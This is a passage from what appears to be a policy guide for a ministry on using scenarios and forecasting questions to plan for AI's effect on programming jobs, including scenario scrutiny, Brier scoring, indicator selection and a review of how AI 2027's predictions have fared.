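A policy can score 70 even if nobody has worked out how it would succeed. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo challenge anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The scenario's writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. They argue that many proposals run into trouble at this point, and they describe six faults that the exercise can expose. All six could appear in the ministry's plans.

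| Fault | Example from the post | What it might look like at the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing to values without saying what to do | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | A fair transition for every programmer |
| Relying on a bad analogy | Retraining worked after earlier waves of automation | Typists found other office jobs, so programmers will too |
| Not following a goal through | Beat China to AGI | Train 10,000 programmers, with no idea who will hire them |
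| Assuming that actors ignore their interests | Countries sign a treaty and don't look for ways to break out of it | Firms train juniors whom their competitors will then hire |
| Contradicting another part of the plan | The US and China agree to pause before anyone can verify a pause | The course opens in six months, but finding teachers takes a year |
| Missing the main problem | A liability law in the middle of a race to superintelligence | Better careers advice while junior posts disappear |

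The verification example comes from work on the scenario that became *AI 2040*. When its writers noticed the contradiction, they added an earlier crash programme to develop verification technology, which changed what they wanted governments to do first.

The retraining example raises a problem for the ministry. After earlier waves of automation, displaced workers moved into new kinds of jobs. Turner and Kokotajlo point out that AI able to do all knowledge work could also do many of those new jobs. People might move to manual work, or to jobs where customers want a human being, but there may not be enough such jobs, and robots might take over the manual ones. The ministry's collapse scenario is less extreme because it concerns only programmers. Even so, an official who writes it out will have to say who employs the first 5,000 people when they finish the new course. The ministry can then check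 the answer with those employers, such as hospitals.

A policy that passes the test may still not be good. Turner and Kokotajlo compare the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint and a cost estimate. A firm that supplies both may still not get the contract, but the documents make unrealistic bids easier to spot. A determined author can nearly always find some future in which a favourite policy works, so the ministry should also ask how much the author had to change the scenario they actually expect to make the policy work. The post recommends this check for proposals that aim only to improve one part of a larger plan.

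One reader objected to the equilibrium question because leaders don't always follow their country's interests, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls. The post allows exceptions but asks authors to state the reason for each. That seems a fair answer, though a scenario with many exceptions will be hard to use.

Turner and Kokotajlo also list the drawbacks. Readers may argue about details that don't matter, and a busy official may not read the scenario at all. Authors can become more confident just because they have written in concrete detail, and may come to plan for only one future. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that a more detailed scenario is less likely to come true. The authors' remedy is to choose policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and the ministry already has its table for this.

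### From scenarios to scored questions

Some of the events leading to a 2030 scenario would happen much earlier, so they can be checked before the scenario itself. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a two-day workshop in 2023 to turn scenarios into forecasting questions. They began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI takes off and how far companies and countries cooperate. Experts named the developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the 20 or so most important developments, participants looked for US policies or agreements between leading AI companies that might make a difference, and the organisers developed questions about them. Teams of technical and policy experts, each with at least one professional forecaster, then estimated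 the probabilities.

Writing a scorable question takes some ingenuity. The workshop counted a disaster as a "moderate catastrophe" if it led a head of state, minister or similarly senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. This is easy to check, but it measures politics as well as harm, because a minister might comment on a small accident before an election and keep quiet about a serious one.

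One pair of Metaculus forecasts put the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51 or 68 per cent, depending on hardware policy. The gap suggests that the policy matters, but only five or six people answered each question on average, and replacing one person in a group that small can move the median by as much. The comparison is more reliable if the same people gave both estimates. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. At most one forecast in any such pair can be scored, because a government either adopts the policy or doesn't.

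Even a scenario written for another purpose can contain checkable claims. One group at the workshop wrote a story in which OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025 and China stays at least five years behind the leading language models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but a review by the AI Futures Project in August 2026 cites an analysis that puts China's best models about seven months behind.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, later ran a separate project also called AI Pathways. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios for it after interviews and several rounds of comments, with 13 contributors named for each. In one, people get many of the benefits of AGI from powerful but controllable tools with limited agency. In the other, decentralised groups speed up defensive technologies. The institute chose these futures because people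 often mention them but rarely describe them in detail. It then worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about important milestones in each scenario.

The institute also offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on these questions. Rewarding comments makes sense when a milestone may be years away, because a good argument is useful immediately. But the prize can go to a persuasive commenter whose forecast turns out to be wrong. If the world misses a milestone, readers learn only that it hasn't taken that path so far, since the scenarios depend on people choosing to build those systems.

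Once the outcome is known, forecasts are usually scored with the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. On the ministry's panel, A put the chance that a major insurer would cover unchecked AI code by the end of 2027 at 60 per cent, and B put it at 20. If an insurer does, A scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and B scores 0.64. If none does, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.04. One question is too little to judge by, but after 20 or 30 the ministry will have a fair idea of whose estimates to trust.

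### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator should distinguish between the scenarios, appear early enough to act on and be visible to people outside the companies, but few meet all three criteria. The ministry's panel can compare candidates by estimating how likely each one is to appear if junior hiring is going to collapse and how likely it is to appear if it isn't. The figures here are again illustrative.

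| Possible indicator | Chance if hiring will collapse | Chance if it won't | Ratio | When it would appear | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the top score on a coding benchmark | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 2027 | Anyone |
| AI leads most research at a frontier company | 60% | 20% | 3 | 2027 | The company |
| A major insurer covers unchecked AI code | 60% | 15% | 4 | Late 2027 | Anyone |
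| Vacancies for junior programmers halve | 90% | 10% | 9 | 2029 | Anyone |

Vacancies separate the scenarios best, but by the time they fall by half, the students who needed the warning will have almost finished their courses. Only the company knows what share of its research is led by AI, unless it publishes the figure. The insurers' decision has a lower ratio than vacancies, but it comes about two years sooner and anyone can look it up.

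Benchmark scores are easy to observe but are often poor evidence of which scenario is unfolding. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, so the scores are some evidence about timelines. But a high score gives sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor no reason to change their minds, since they already accept that scores may rise quickly.

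The ministry can combine the indicator with its policy table. Suppose it puts the chance of a collapse at 40 per cent, where preparing a course is the best policy. If an insurer covers unchecked code, the odds of a collapse rise fourfold, from 0.67 to 2.67, and the chance rises to 73 per cent. If no insurer does, the odds are multiplied by 0.40 / 0.85, or 0.47, and the chance falls to 24 per cent. As long as the three milder scenarios remain equally likely, the ministry should switch to retraining in the first case and to expansion in the second. The indicator is worth watching because either result would change the policy. The ministry should write down both responses now and name the official who will check the indicator, because someone will have a reason to delay for another year in 2027.

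### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Kokotajlo and colleagues said that the goal of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first nine months with events. It estimated a pace of progress for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For instance, the scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

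Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly as expected. Most of the descriptive claims were also correct, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. However, the race between American companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

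The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged first within categories and then across them, which gave 58 to 66 per cent, and they summarised this as roughly 65. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The results differ because averaging by category gives computing power less weight. For example, if seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace and eight others, in four categories of two, are at half pace, the average of all 15 is 73 per cent but the average of the five categories is 60. The authors preferred categories because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than measures of capability are. That choice is reasonable, and it gave the lower figure.

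At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an event it placed at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would come after about 51 months, in mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their revised forecast placed the leap from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures and the averaging method. By then it had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which actual scores had fallen far short of, and those for computing power in late 2025. It also estimated the speedup from AI separately for public and internal systems. These changes in method may explain part of the rise. The project judged the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 less accurate, since there was no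 sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects and given top priority to acquiring computing power. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI, though the team wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey.

By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had revised their view again. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model. The new figure covers only the speedup from AI, so it can't replace the overall grade. It also rests on evidence that Anthropic partly redacted, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses.

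In the update, every author now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent. In principle, events will settle this within about a year. But the milestone is defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems, and outsiders can't easily observe that preference.

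### The limits of grading one's own scenario

The speedup from AI also shows most clearly how much judgement goes into a grade. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts called it the most important part of the forecast and pointed to the authors' own grade of only 17 per cent. The critic first took this to mean that the speedup was 17 per cent of the predicted size, but edited the post after Lifland explained that the figure measures the pace of progress. Kokotajlo added that the speedup had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. *AI 2027* came out before METR released the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers, and the AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high.

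An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a scenario starts with AI making research 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.6 a year later. The actual figure at the end of the year is 1.35, and new evidence shows that the starting figure was really 1.1. Measured from the original starting point, the speedup has grown by 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, or 17 per cent. Measured from the corrected one, it has grown by 0.25, or 83 per cent. Both percentages are correct, and a grader should publish both, because the lower one includes the error in the starting figure while the higher one measures only the change since then.

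The measured pace of progress on task horizons also depended on the forecast used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

Outsiders can also object to the measure a forecast uses. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared *AI 2027* with data from inside two companies. At OpenAI, AI systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. The task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times longer. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* used METR's scale and warned that real work might be different, so the gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong on its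 own measure. The gap still matters to the ministry, which wants to know about real work in firms.

Some claims cannot be graded at all. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can yet score the claim that an AI system is aligned as they would score a benchmark. Another reader, commenting on Second Thoughts, described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which little out of the ordinary happens until early 2027 and one in which AI then suddenly takes over most office work. Accuracy in the first story is weak evidence for the second, because people who expect no such leap could have predicted much the same for 2025.

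The authors deserve credit for publishing their calculations and their misses, which few scenario writers do. Their grades are easier to interpret alongside those of other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A scenario that predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred was therefore more accurate than many forecasts that predicted slower progress. But anyone who predicted rapid progress will look good when tested on a period of rapid progress.

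The ministry can avoid most of these problems by fixing the rules in advance. It could list the predictions, their starting values and the averaging method on the day it publishes, and ask its statistics office to grade the predictions. If a prediction later looks badly chosen, the office can report the result with and without it.

### Does working with scenarios improve judgement?

If one scenario matches events well, that doesn't show that writing it made anyone a better forecaster. The forecasts in *AI 2027* might have been just as accurate if they had been made with a spreadsheet. To find out whether scenarios help, researchers have to compare people who work with them to people who don't, and the best-known experiments of this kind were not about AI.

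In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported that people generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This helps if they were overconfident, as most people are. If someone is 90 per cent sure of each of ten ranges and only five contain the right answer, the ranges are too narrow. But wider ranges aren't necessarily better, so width alone doesn't show that the scenarios helped.

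In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that going through the full scenario process reduced the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss. For example, an official might approve a plan described as saving 600 of 1,000 jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 400.

Results from experienced professionals are less encouraging. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport experts to judge long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The experts did not become reliably less confident. They tended to like an investment more after a scenario where it did well and less after one where it did badly, although those who used several scenarios moved towards more flexible options. Preparing a course is a flexible option, so the ministry should check whether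 its panel prefers it for its merits or because the exercise favours flexibility.

Scenarios can also do harm by making the outcomes they describe seem more likely. Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then rated the outcome they had imagined as more likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported a similar effect among specialists. When they considered many detailed futures for a country, they assigned them probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this because they could find something plausible in almost every story.

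Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), which discusses risk assessment in general, warns that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to anchor, meaning that they base every later judgement on their first estimate. The ministry therefore faces a risk either way, because one vivid scenario can fix the panel's attention and a whole set can lead the panel to overestimate the probability of each scenario.

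The inflation is fairly easy to detect. Suppose the panel considers the ministry's four scenarios one at a time and gives each a 40 per cent chance. If the four exclude one another and cover every possibility, the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 160. Dividing each by 1.6 gives 25 per cent. On the ministry's scores, preparing a course is the best policy if a collapse has a 40 per cent chance, but expansion is slightly better at 25 per cent. Nobody would notice the error if the organisers asked only about the collapse. The correction is crude because the most vivid scenario's probability was probably inflated more than the others. It is better to have people estimate all four together before they read the stories.

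For AI, the Metaculus workshop produced forecasts but had no comparison group, and Lifland and Griffin's survey asked participants only whether they had found the exercise worthwhile, so neither shows whether writing scenarios improves forecasts. The ministry could fill a little of this gap by running a test with its own panel. Half the panel, chosen at random, would write scenarios while the other half spent the same time reading the baseline. Both halves would then answer the same 20 questions about the next 12 months, and the ministry would compare their Brier scores a year later. With ten people in each half, only a large difference would mean much, but other ministries could repeat the test and pool the results.
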